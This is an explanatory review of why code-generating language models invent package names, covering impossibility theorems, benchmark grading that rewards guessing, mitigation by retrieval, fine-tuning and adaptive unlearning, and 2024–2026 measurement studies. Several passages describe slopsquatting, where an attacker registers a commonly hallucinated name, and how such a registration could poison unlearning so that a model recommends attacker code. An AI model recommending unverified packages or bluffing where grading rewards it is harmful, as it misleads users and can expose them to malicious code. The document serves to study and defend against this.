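Their guarantee requires users' inputs to follow the same distribution as the training data. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that this condition is unrealistic. In an open world, a system faces tasks and circumstances that nobody foresaw during training, and past patterns may not continue. He distinguishes false memorisation, in which a model contradicts its own training data, from false generalisation, in which it wrongly extends a pattern to a new case. Developers can in principle correct false memorisation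 by adjusting the model until it matches the data, but Xu considers false generalisation inevitable. The guess that pandas has a `to_yaml` function is a false generalisation.

Bowen Xu also rejects parts of the original theorem. He argues that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a training set could in theory contain them all. In practice there are far too many, as the count of 20-character texts shows. He also objects to treating every error as a hallucination and to counting "I don't know" as an error.

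Unlike the computability theorem, the open-world argument does not prove that a model must sometimes be wrong. It shows only that the model's guesses have no guarantee of being right, which is a good reason to doubt that they always will be. Bowen Xu considers abstention an inadequate remedy, because a system that answers only what it has memorised is little more than a database. A system told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to double 1. Xu also argues that training a second model to detect hallucinations only moves the problem to the detector, which must generalise too. This is a fair objection to trained detectors, but a registry lookup does not need to generalise because it checks the current list.

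### What abstention costs

A model can avoid all mistakes by never answering, so the harder question is how much it can answer without making any. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, calls a system sound if its definite answers are always correct, and says it covers a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to each of them. For some sets of questions, no program that always finishes can be sound and also cover the whole set.

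Imamura's example concerns the statements that a standard theory of arithmetic can prove and those it can refute. Even a program that may abstain on every statement the theory leaves undecided cannot answer "yes" to all the provable statements and "no" to all the refutable ones. Mathematicians call two such sets computably inseparable.

The same difficulty arises with code. Suppose that `checker` reads a program's source code and predicts whether the program prints "yes" or "no". It may abstain if the program does neither, but it must always finish. Someone then gives it this program:

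```python
from tools import checker

source = open(__file__).read()      # the program's own source code
print("no" if checker(source) == "yes" else "yes")
```

The program prints the opposite of the checker's "yes" or "no" prediction. If the checker abstains, the program prints "yes", so the checker has failed to cover a program it was supposed to cover.

The checker could instead run each program and wait for the output. That would give the right answer for every program that prints "yes" or "no", but the checker would wait forever if a program never stopped. (Here it would also keep running itself forever.) A time limit solves this by making the checker abstain when a program takes too long, but it then also abstains on slow programs that would have printed an answer.

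Imamura presents the result as an application of classical theorems and says it does not estimate how often models hallucinate. The obstacle disappears in some restricted areas. For example, an algorithm can determine whether any statement is true in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication.

### Validity against breadth

A model that generates text has more freedom than one that must answer a given question, because it can avoid texts whose validity is uncertain. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid texts, from a possibly infinite list of candidates. It reveals the texts in that language one at a time. After each one, the generator must produce a valid text that it has not yet seen, and it gets no feedback on whether it succeeded.

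Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a generator can always reach a point after which it makes no more errors. This is surprising because it is often impossible to work out which language the adversary picked, however many examples the adversary reveals. Suppose one candidate contains all texts and another only those of even length. As long as every example has even length, the generator can produce other texts of even length, which are valid whichever of the two the adversary picked. With infinitely many candidates, the generator may have to keep narrowing its output in this way forever and can end up using only a small part of the language.

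Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a generator can be capable of producing every valid text without ever producing an invalid one. They prove that this is impossible whenever the language cannot be identified, which is the case for most interesting lists of candidate languages. Such a generator would reveal exactly which texts belong to the language, which would be enough to identify it. The result covers any model that writes one token at a time, even one that can call a code interpreter. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, prove a similar trade-off.

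The conflict is milder if partial breadth is enough. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, describe their earlier proof that an eventually error-free generator can always cover half of the language, measured along a ranked list of its texts. It cannot guarantee more because the adversary can reveal the other half first. But if the generator must also cover a fair share of every large region of the language, it can guarantee nothing for some lists of candidates. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the generator keep making errors at a limited rate. This helps only with collections of languages too large to put in a numbered list, and the generator still fails on some of those.

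For a coding model, the safe but narrow strategy would be to use only well-known functions. However, the theorems assume that the generator sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if the generator also sees examples labelled as invalid, full breadth without errors becomes possible for any list of candidates. Programming readily supplies such examples, because a failed installation or a `TypeError` shows that something does not exist. The proof covers only what happens eventually, not how many examples a real model would need.

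Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, instead treats a model's internal components as bidders in an auction. In this setting, four goals conflict: components report their knowledge truthfully, the combined answer adds no unsupported confidence, every relevant component takes part, and the answer is the best the available knowledge allows. The main theorem requires the components to compete over a fact they all hold. Two further versions depend on particular rules for crediting each component. In the version for transformers (the usual design of language models), dividing the model into components differently changes the result even though the model's output stays the same. Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence and states that the theorem does not prove any output false, so the theorem gives no reason to expect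 a model to invent a package name.

### Looking up a name and judging a program

A program can always determine whether PyPI has a package called `securehashlib`, because the registry is a finite list that it can search. The diagonal argument does not apply here because the registry's contents are fixed at the time of the search.

An appendix by Xu and colleagues describes a kind of model that could learn such a list. They consider functions that return zero for all but finitely many inputs. A model can answer "zero" unless its training data has shown otherwise, and it makes no more errors once it has seen every exception. For packages, the model would treat every name as invented until it appears in a copy of the registry. This would work perfectly if the registry never changed, but people constantly add and remove packages, so a system needs to consult the live registry.

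Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to a model that receives outside knowledge about the ground truth. Extra computing power alone does not avoid the theorem, because a model combined with a calculator is still a program the theorem covers. Shi and colleagues treat retrieval as an oracle, a source that always returns the correct answer, and prove that a model with an oracle need never hallucinate on a suitable set of questions. This is true almost by definition, since their proof takes the ground truth to be whatever the oracle returns, and the model copies it. A live package registry is close to an oracle for whether a package name exists, but it cannot show whether the package does what the user needs.

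The functions and parameters in one version of a library are mostly a matter of lookup too. Python makes this less tidy by allowing programs to create new functions as they run. It is also harder to tell whether a program will ever reach an invented name:

```python
n = 1
while not has_property(n):
    n += 1
import securehashlib      # runs only if the search ends
```

No general method can determine whether searches like this one will end, but a checker can still report the missing package without working out whether the last line will run.

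Whether an arbitrary program meets its specification is undecidable, meaning that no checker can always finish with the right answer. Suppose the specification is to print "done". If we add a final line that prints "done" to any program that prints nothing and cannot crash, the new program meets the specification exactly when the original stops. A perfect checker would therefore solve the halting problem.

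The result still allows a model to write correct programs. A checker has to deal with whatever program it receives, but a model could be restricted to releasing only programs that come with a formal proof of correctness, since checking a finished proof is a routine computation. Such a system would never release code that violates its formal specification, but it would have to decline some requests. The specification could also fail to capture what the user wanted.

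Computability theory therefore gives no reason to call the hallucination of package names inherent. It can be called inherent only in the statistical sense, which applies to a calibrated base model working from memory. Computability theory does set an inherent limit on guarantees about the behaviour of arbitrary programs, because no system can always give a definite answer about that behaviour and always be right. Most of the errors this allows are ordinary bugs rather than hallucinations, unless the model also makes a false claim about its code, such as a comment stating that a loop always ends.

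## How grading rewards guessing, and attempts to train it out

None of these theorems prevents a finished assistant from answering "I don't know" when it is unsure whether a function exists, and developers can try to teach it to do so during post-training. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that developers often encourage guessing instead, because they judge models by tests that reward it.

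### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model is 60% sure that a library function has a certain parameter, using the parameter earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing would still score higher on average if the model were only 2% sure. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The grader accepts at least one plausible answer, so at least one answer has an expected score above zero.

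If two models know the same facts but only one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses will tend to score higher. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy.

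The same incentive exists in coding. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a software project and runs unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) on the model's patch. A patch that depends on an invented function will usually fail and score zero, but submitting no patch also scores zero, so the model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance may still rank below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

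The argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess has a reasonable chance of being right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which examines four dominant benchmarks, points out that guessing an open-ended answer helps only if the model has some information about the right one. A model with no information about a parameter's name gains almost nothing by inventing one, though it loses nothing either.

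Benchmark scores influence models mainly because developers use them to choose between training data, methods and finished models. Some developers also train directly on benchmark problems. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* attributes to this practice a link Yin found between training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and hallucinated tools. A new scoring rule for a public benchmark would change which models look best, but it would change training only where developers train on that benchmark. A developer who rewards a model for passing unit tests would have to change that reward separately.

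### Stating the price of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the confidence target is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

```
p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)
```

points from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For the model that is 60% sure of its parameter, the choice depends on the target:

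| Target t | Cost of an error | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pass-or-fail) | 0 | +0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The journal version gives the correct figure of 3. It also describes an equivalent rule that is easier to explain, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns 0. With t = 0.75, a model that is 60% confident should abstain, because abstaining earns 0.75 points and answering would earn 0.6 on average.

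A penalty can reverse the ranking of two coding models. Suppose that both attempt 100 bug reports with the following made-up results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 50 | 46 |
| Wrong patches | 50 | 10 |
| Declined | 0 | 44 |
| Pass-or-fail score | 50 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −100 | 16 |

Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues build on this idea by proposing that the question state the penalty, because the penalty determines how confident a model should be before answering. They also want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to use such penalties, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

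Developers can also state such a rule in an ordinary prompt. One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Answering has the higher expected score only above 70% confidence, so a model that is 60% sure should abstain. A model that abstains is still asked for its best guess, which lets researchers check whether the abstention was justified.

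Kalai and colleagues tested how a simple remedy for hallucination scores under different grading rules, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The reported scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of questions, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the remedy. But with a penalty of 1 for each error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models also had lower accuracy and higher penalised scores with the remedy.

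When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the remedy improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty the model never abstained, so the gain there came only from picking the better of its two answers. Stating the rule also made the models more cautious, but without the remedy all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

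Checking whether two answers agree would also miss many invented packages. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) reran 500 prompts that had produced invented packages, each ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same invented name came back every time.

### Adoption and objections

Anthropic seems to have adopted a score that penalizes errors. Kalai and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report published with the model in 2026, for a "net score" that gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an error. Under this score, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. It is unclear whether any coding benchmark has made a similar change. WildBench is still the only benchmark reviewed in the April 2026 article that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty.

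One difficulty with applying the proposal to code is that a program contains many names. If a model is 95% sure of each of ten names, and the errors are independent, the whole program has only about a 60% chance of being free of invented names. At a target of 0.75, the model should decline to write the program. A programmer would probably rather have it with the doubtful names marked. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories of correct, incorrect and abstaining are too simple, and that a model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question.

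The right confidence target also depends on how much harm an error would do. An invented parameter may cause a `TypeError` within seconds, while an invented package could lead someone to install an attacker's code. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties should ideally reflect such differences, but consider this impractical for a shared benchmark. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target, so a model could do well on these tests and still misjudge how careful to be in ordinary use.

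It may also be hard to train one model to follow every target. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a single model could be the best at all of them if each question states its target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train such a model by varying the target between questions and applying the matching penalty. It also cites an argument that a model of limited capacity cannot adapt to every penalty at once. The model may also learn to abstain on every question, since this guarantees a score of zero.

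A more basic objection is that penalties only discourage guesses the model treats as uncertain. If a model gives an invented name a 95% chance of being right, it should still use the name at any of the targets in the table above. The negative scores at high penalties suggest that this overconfidence is common, at least on factual questions. Better grading would therefore need to be combined with training that improves the model's estimates of whether it is right.

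### Whether models recognise their own inventions

A model might be able to identify a package name as doubtful and still write it. To test this, Spracklen and colleagues took real and invented names from the output of four models and asked each model whether they were valid Python packages. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder correctly classified more than 75% of the names they had generated. They were about as accurate on names from other models.

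The usual measures for such a test are precision, the share of positive verdicts that are right, and recall, the share of true cases that the model finds. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.89 on both when judging names it had generated. CodeLlama scored 0.66 for precision and 0.60 for recall, because it called most names valid.

This fits the view of Kalai and colleagues that judging an answer is easier than generating one. It also suggests that models invent some names despite having relevant knowledge, since three of the four could often reject those names when asked. But all four models are now old, and answering a direct question about one name is easier than avoiding invented names in a long programming task, where nothing prompts the model to check.

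### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

Spracklen and colleagues then tried to get two small open models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B, to invent fewer packages. The number in each name is the model's count of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, in billions. They chose these models because DeepSeek had been among the best in their earlier tests and CodeLlama among the worst.

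The first method was retrieval. The researchers took the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI and had another model, Llama 2, write questions that each package could help answer. This gave them 65,000 short statements linking a package to a use. For each request, software found the five statements closest in meaning to it and added them to the prompt.

For self-checking, the model classified each package it had named as valid or invalid. If it classified one as invalid, it was instructed not to use that package and generated a new answer, up to five times.

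The third method was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers collected 560,000 responses from their earlier experiments, after filtering out invented packages. Each example paired a request or a piece of code with a list of real packages. The final condition combined all three methods.

The table gives invented names as a share of all the package names that each model produced:

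| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Retrieval halved CodeLlama's hallucination rate but cut DeepSeek's by only about a quarter. Self-checking barely changed CodeLlama's rate, as expected from a model that classifies most names as valid. More surprisingly, it reduced DeepSeek's rate by only 19%, even though DeepSeek was good at recognising names it had invented.

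A rough calculation shows one possible reason. Suppose DeepSeek classifies 80% of real names and 80% of invented names correctly. If about 16 out of 100 names are invented, it rejects 13 of them, but it also rejects 17 of the 84 real names. So 17 of the 30 rejections are mistakes, and each mistake leads to a new answer that may contain a new invented name. Some invented names are also persistent, so the model may repeat them when it generates another answer.

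Fine-tuning worked best by far, but it damaged the models' ability to write code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the share that DeepSeek solved on its first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the methods as maintaining code quality. The drop in scores may be due to the training examples, which taught the models to respond with lists of packages instead of code.

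The combined method uses the fine-tuned models, so it presumably has the same drawback, and it lowers the rates only slightly further. Retrieval and self-checking leave the model unchanged, and Spracklen and colleagues call them promising alternatives until someone finds a less harmful way to fine-tune.

### Adaptive unlearning

In May 2026, two of the same researchers and their co-authors published a more targeted method, adaptive unlearning, in *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026). Machine unlearning usually means making a trained model forget particular data, such as private information, without retraining it from scratch. Nobody can list in advance every package name a model might invent, so the method has to find new examples as it goes.

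The researchers began with 20 programming requests for which the original model had named both real and invented packages. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The current model writes five answers to each request.
2. Software collects the package names from install commands in the answers, and also asks the model which packages its code needs. It looks up every name in a saved copy of the PyPI catalogue.
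3. The software labels each token as part of an invented package name, part of a real package name, or anything else.
4. Training lowers the probability of the invented names, raises the probability of the real ones and keeps all other tokens close to their original probabilities. It goes over the same saved answers several times before the model writes new ones.
5. Once a request no longer produces inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewords the original request without changing the task or the libraries it needs. The process then starts again with the new wording.

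The training loss adds up one term for each kind of token:

```
1.00 × (loss on real names) + 1.25 × (loss on invented names)
                            + 1.00 × (loss on other tokens)
```

For real names and other tokens, this is the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. For invented names, the researchers use a method called negative preference optimization. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to an invented name, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss simplifies to

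```
log(1 + r^β)
```

where β is a positive number that controls the strength of the effect. With β = 1, the loss is about 0.69 at the start, when r = 1. It drops to about 0.01 once the name has become a hundred times less likely. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the pressure fades as the name disappears. A simpler method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the unwanted text as badly as possible. That objective has no such limit, and it can damage other abilities if training goes too far.

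The third term was essential. In an early version, training acted only on the tokens in package names. The model became much worse at coding and sometimes kept generating text without stopping.

One example in the paper is a request for a web framework that supports WSGI and ASGI, two standards for connecting Python programs to web servers. The original model gave high probabilities to two invented packages, `wsgi` and `asgi`. During training, those probabilities fell towards zero, while the probabilities of the real packages `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` rose from near zero to near certainty. The method therefore teaches the model to replace invented names with real ones rather than to abstain.

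Spracklen and colleagues tested two DeepSeek Coder models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, against three other unlearning methods. One of these, partial model collapse, trains a model repeatedly on selected examples of its own output. The table shows invented names as a share of all package names, and the average score on four versions of two coding benchmarks:

| Method | 7B: invented | 7B: coding | 16B: invented | 16B: coding |
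|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| Negative preference optimization alone | 14.2% | 66.1 | 17.6% | 76.2 |
| Partial model collapse | 11.8% | 51.7 | 16.7% | 67.8 |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |

Adaptive unlearning cut the smaller model's hallucination rate by 88% without lowering its average coding score. It cut the larger model's rate by 78%, but that model's average coding score fell by 4.2 points. With gradient ascent, the larger model hallucinated more than with adaptive unlearning but kept its coding score, so the choice between the methods depends on whether a developer cares more about reducing hallucination or preserving coding ability. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the larger model's score fell because it uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for each token,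 which scatters the training signal.

Both terms in the training signal helped. The smaller model's rate was 12.1% without the term that suppresses invented names and 12.4% without the term that reinforces real ones. Rewording the requests also lowered the rate, from 10.7% or 12.7% with no rewordings (the paper gives both figures) to 3.9% with six. With ten rewordings, the rate rose again to 6.3%.

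The 40 test requests were new to the models, but ChatGPT had written them as variants of the 20 requests used in training, so the results show that the effect survives a change of wording, but not that it carries over to unrelated tasks. The researchers also chose requests that triggered many inventions, so the starting rates do not represent normal use. The comparison between methods was loosely controlled as well. In the smaller model, adaptive unlearning used a learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step) five times that of the other methods. For runs that hit a time limit, the researchers reported the best saved version of the model.

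The change was also less confined to package names than the word "surgical" in the paper's title suggests. The researchers compared the smaller model before and after training using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. It was 1.42 for questions about packages, 0.99 for general instructions and 0.08 for ordinary code. They did not test whether the model had become worse at following general instructions.

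The method checks only whether a package appears in its copy of the registry, so training can reinforce the use of a real package that does not suit the task. It can also suppress the use of a legitimate package that its developers distribute outside PyPI. The researchers think the approach could extend to other areas with a definite list of what exists, such as API specifications, where it would cover invented functions and parameters, but they have not tried this.

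A malicious registration would do more harm. Suppose an attacker noticed that models tend to invent the name `securehashlib` and has already published a package under it. The lookup now labels the package as real, so training makes the model more likely to recommend it. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake, and the measured rate of invented packages would still fall. Spracklen and colleagues therefore call for a saved copy of the registry, audited for such packages before training begins.

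## How often generated code names packages that do not exist

To measure how often a model invents packages, researchers give it thousands of programming requests, collect the package names from its answers and count those missing from the registry. Collecting the names is difficult because code rarely states which packages it needs. For example, the line `import yaml` names a module, a unit of code that a program can load, but the package containing it is called PyYAML. Looking up `yaml` could therefore count a correct line as an invention. Researchers handle this problem in different ways, and their choice has a large effect on the results.

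### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024. About half of their requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Llama 2 generated the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Each model answered 19,200 requests in Python, and 14 of the 16 answered another 19,200 in JavaScript, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

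In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) got the package names mostly by asking the models for them. They showed each program to the model that had written it and asked which packages the program needed. They also repeated the original request and asked which packages would help. They compare these questions to what a developer might do after an error message about a missing module. They also searched the answers for install commands, but these appeared in only about 7% of the output.

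The models produced 2.23 million package names, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) were missing from lists of PyPI and npm packages dated 10 January 2024. These included 205,474 distinct names. The 440,445 are references to packages, and one request could produce several, though some press accounts wrongly describe them as code samples.

The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The commercial models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, all from OpenAI. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript. CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 26.12% in Python and 35.71% in JavaScript.

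These figures describe how models answer when asked for packages more than the code they write. According to the paper's detailed results, only about 3% of the names came from install commands, and about 13% of those did not exist. The other 97% came from replies that the model was told to begin with a package name, even if the program needed no package. A model given that instruction may well name a standard library module that PyPI does not list.

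When a request that had produced an invented name was repeated ten times, the name usually came back either every time (43%) or never (39%). Different models mostly invented different names, and 81% of the distinct names were never produced by more than one model.

Few of the names look like typing errors. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two single-character changes of a real package, and nearly half were at least six changes away. Packages that were once on PyPI but have since disappeared explained only 133 of 76,489 names. Confusion between languages was more common, as 8.7% of the invented Python names belong to real JavaScript packages.

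The rate also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. For the OpenAI models, the rate rose only slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1, but at the maximum of 2 it reached 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Limiting the choice to more probable tokens did not lower the rate, which makes sense if many invented names are the most probable continuation.

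### The same requests on 2026 models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, reports that 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions named packages that do not exist. Early versions gave a range of 4.62% to 6.10%, which people still widely repeat.

The table also shows how many answers contained at least one invented package. The last column is calculated from the other figures and leaves out refusals, which Churilov defines as answers in which the model declined or returned no usable code.

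| Model | Share of package mentions | Share of all answers | Refusals | Share of answers excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest rate per answer. It returned no usable code for almost a third of the requests, and these replies, counted as refusals, cannot contain an invented package. When refusals are excluded, Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate on both measures. Some of the refusals may be correct answers, because they include replies of "none", which could be right for a Stack Overflow question that needs no code. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting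 to save money, so the model might do better in normal use.

These tests do not show whether models have improved since 2024, because their procedures differed. GPT-4 Turbo's rate for both languages together was about 3.8%, close to that of Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-4 Turbo supplied about 3.4 names per request in the earlier tests, while the 2026 models supplied between 0.5 and 0.9. As a result, GPT-4 Turbo produced about 12.6 invented names per 100 requests, compared with 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of that difference could arise because the earlier tests also asked models for lists of packages, whereas Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines. A fair comparison would run old and new models through the same procedure.

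Churilov also reports that the gap between open and commercial models has closed at the frontier, because DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, falls within the range of the other models' rates. Small open models still do much worse. Djire and colleagues tested eight of them, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, against registry lists from March 2026. Between 16.1% and 47.9% of the packages they recommended in four languages did not exist. These models had to list packages, as in the 2024 tests, which may have raised their rates. Most of the open models in the 2024 tests were also small, so the original gap may have been due more to size than to openness.

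The shared set of requests also has weaknesses. It has been public since January 2025, so the 2026 models may have seen it in training, which would probably lower their rates. Churilov did not test them on new requests. Even the questions labelled "recent" date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about newer libraries. Some requests also name the library to use, such as Selenium, which gives the model part of the answer.

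### What the corrections changed

The corrections in version 4 lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they reduced the number of invented mentions as follows:

| Reason for the correction | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Earlier count | 1,394 |
| Correct import of a real package with a different name | −189 |
| Package already existed when the model answered | −51 |
| Name that no registry would accept | −44 |
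| Evidence unclear | −11 |
| Spelling variant of a real package | −1 |
| Corrected count | 1,098 |

The largest correction deals with the `yaml` problem. Earlier versions looked up names from import lines as if they were package names. Version 4 uses a published table that matches about 1,157 common import names to their packages. Rarer import names that differ from their package names still count as inventions. A name that appeared even once in an install command is also still treated as a possible invention, because `pip install` fetches the package with exactly that name. The count may therefore still include some correct imports of such names.

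The second-largest correction concerns packages published after the saved package lists were made but before the models answered, which earlier versions counted as invented. Checking the registries later can cause the opposite error, because someone may have registered an invented name since the answer. Churilov therefore checked the live registries in November 2026 and compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer. By then, 25 of the 2,282 distinct invented names had become real packages, but they are still counted as invented.

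A server error can also make a real package look absent. Version 4 counts a name as missing only if two separate lookup methods both fail to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Names that no registry would accept, such as those with spaces or line breaks, are less of a security concern because nobody could publish a package under them. They made up a larger part of the correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 169 mentions.

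Correcting for standard library modules made no difference, because none of the names that earlier versions had flagged was such a module. In the tests by Djire and colleagues, however, these modules can noticeably inflate Python rates. The size of a counting error therefore depends on how researchers collect the names, and no single adjustment would make all published rates comparable.

### Names that every model invents

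The corrections also shortened the list of names that all five models invent to 104. The figure reported earlier was 127, but this was a miscount, as the stored data contained 139 such names. Of the names Churilov removed, 26 came only from correct import lines.

The remaining 104 names are under 5% of the distinct invented names but account for about 42% of all mentions of such names. A slopsquatting attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Four are unavailable because they belong to a section of npm reserved for the makers of the web framework Ember, and PyPI blocks some names too. Within about six months, someone had registered roughly 1% of all the invented names.

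Churilov suggests two reasons why different models invent the same name. One is that companies train them on much the same public text, in which tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name. The other is that models may apply a naming convention too widely. For example, Ember's documentation uses module names such as `@ember/service`, which look like npm packages but exist only inside Ember's main package.

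Just over half of the 104 names are a single character away from a registered package. The 2024 finding that most invented names are far from any real one doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because it covers all the invented Python names, most of which came from only one model. Near misses are also easy to find in registries this large. When Churilov allowed two character changes instead of one, 81 of the 104 names matched a real package, so he stopped using that measure.

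### Why Python and JavaScript changed places

In the 2024 tests, Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented package names more often in JavaScript than in Python, at average rates of 21.3% and 15.8%. Churilov found the opposite for all five models he tested, with invented names making up 4.4% to 6.0% of package mentions in Python and 1.7% to 2.9% in JavaScript. He suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's, which are less consistent.

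How the studies collected package names may explain at least part of the reversal. Krishna and colleagues took names from import lines, as Churilov did, and also found that Python was worse, for nine of 11 models from 2024. Djire and colleagues asked for lists of packages and found no consistent difference. JavaScript was worse for four of their eight models and Python for three, with one tie.

Import lines are a less reliable guide to package names in Python than in JavaScript, because Python modules often have different names from the packages that contain them. JavaScript programs normally import a package under the name used to install it. Any mismatches the researchers failed to correct would therefore raise the Python rate more than the JavaScript rate.

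The two studies also differ on which kind of request led to more nonexistent packages. Stack Overflow questions produced the higher rate in 29 of the 30 tests by Spracklen and colleagues. In Churilov's tests, requests written by Llama 2 produced the higher rate for every model, with pooled rates of about 5% of mentions against 2% to 3% for Stack Overflow. Churilov thinks that synthetic requests may be less like the text that models are trained on. The method could again be partly responsible, since many Stack Overflow questions need no outside package, but the 2024 procedure required one anyway.

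### Model size, later training and the wording of the task

Krishna and colleagues measured the share of answers from 11 models that contained at least one invented package. They tested JavaScript, Python and Rust, whose registry is much smaller than npm or PyPI. For each language, they combined 13 tasks with seven ways of asking and repeated each combination five times, which gave 455 requests. The average share across the models was 14.7% for JavaScript, 23.1% for Python and 24.7% for Rust.

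These rates are high partly because the tasks are difficult. Several involve obsolete equipment; one is to draw a schematic on a Tektronix 4051, a computer from the 1970s. At least one involves a database, StrombergDB, that appears not to exist. One of the seven wordings is also a request for five libraries that can do the task, which makes a model more likely to invent some if it can name only two real ones.

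The researchers conclude that larger models invent fewer packages. The correlation between model size and hallucination rate was −0.54, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about 0.001 suggests, because the calculation treats each model's results in three languages as independent. The size used for GPT-4o, the largest model tested, is also only an outside estimate.

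Individual results show that size is far from the whole explanation:

| Model | Parameters | JavaScript | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion (estimate) | 1.8% | 3.5% | 11.0% |
| Nemotron-Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 0.2% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
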